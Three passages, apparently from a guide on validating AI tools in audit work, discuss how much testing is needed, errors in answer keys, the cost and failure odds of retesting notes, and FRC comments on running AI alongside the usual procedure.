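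One successful run isn't enough to decide how much checking is needed. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of model, task and instructions, and 57 got everything right in at least one demonstration on one document. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy over all cases and the same answer each time. The answer key needs checking too. One of Ahuja's keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake.

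If comparing a note with a known answer takes two minutes, retesting 59 notes takes about two hours. As with the clean audits described earlier, a good tool can fail by bad luck. One that gets only 1% of notes wrong would fail the retest 45% of the time. The FRC says that central testing gives less confidence when staff write their own prompts, and that more extensive review may then be appropriate.

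Until the new version has passed, the team can keep using the old one if the provider still offers it. Otherwise it can check all 20 notes, which takes an extra hour per pack. When a firm has released a tool to only a few teams before full approval, the FRC says those teams often take the more cautious approach of carrying out the usual procedure in full alongside the AI. This gives up the time saving but shows where the two results differ.
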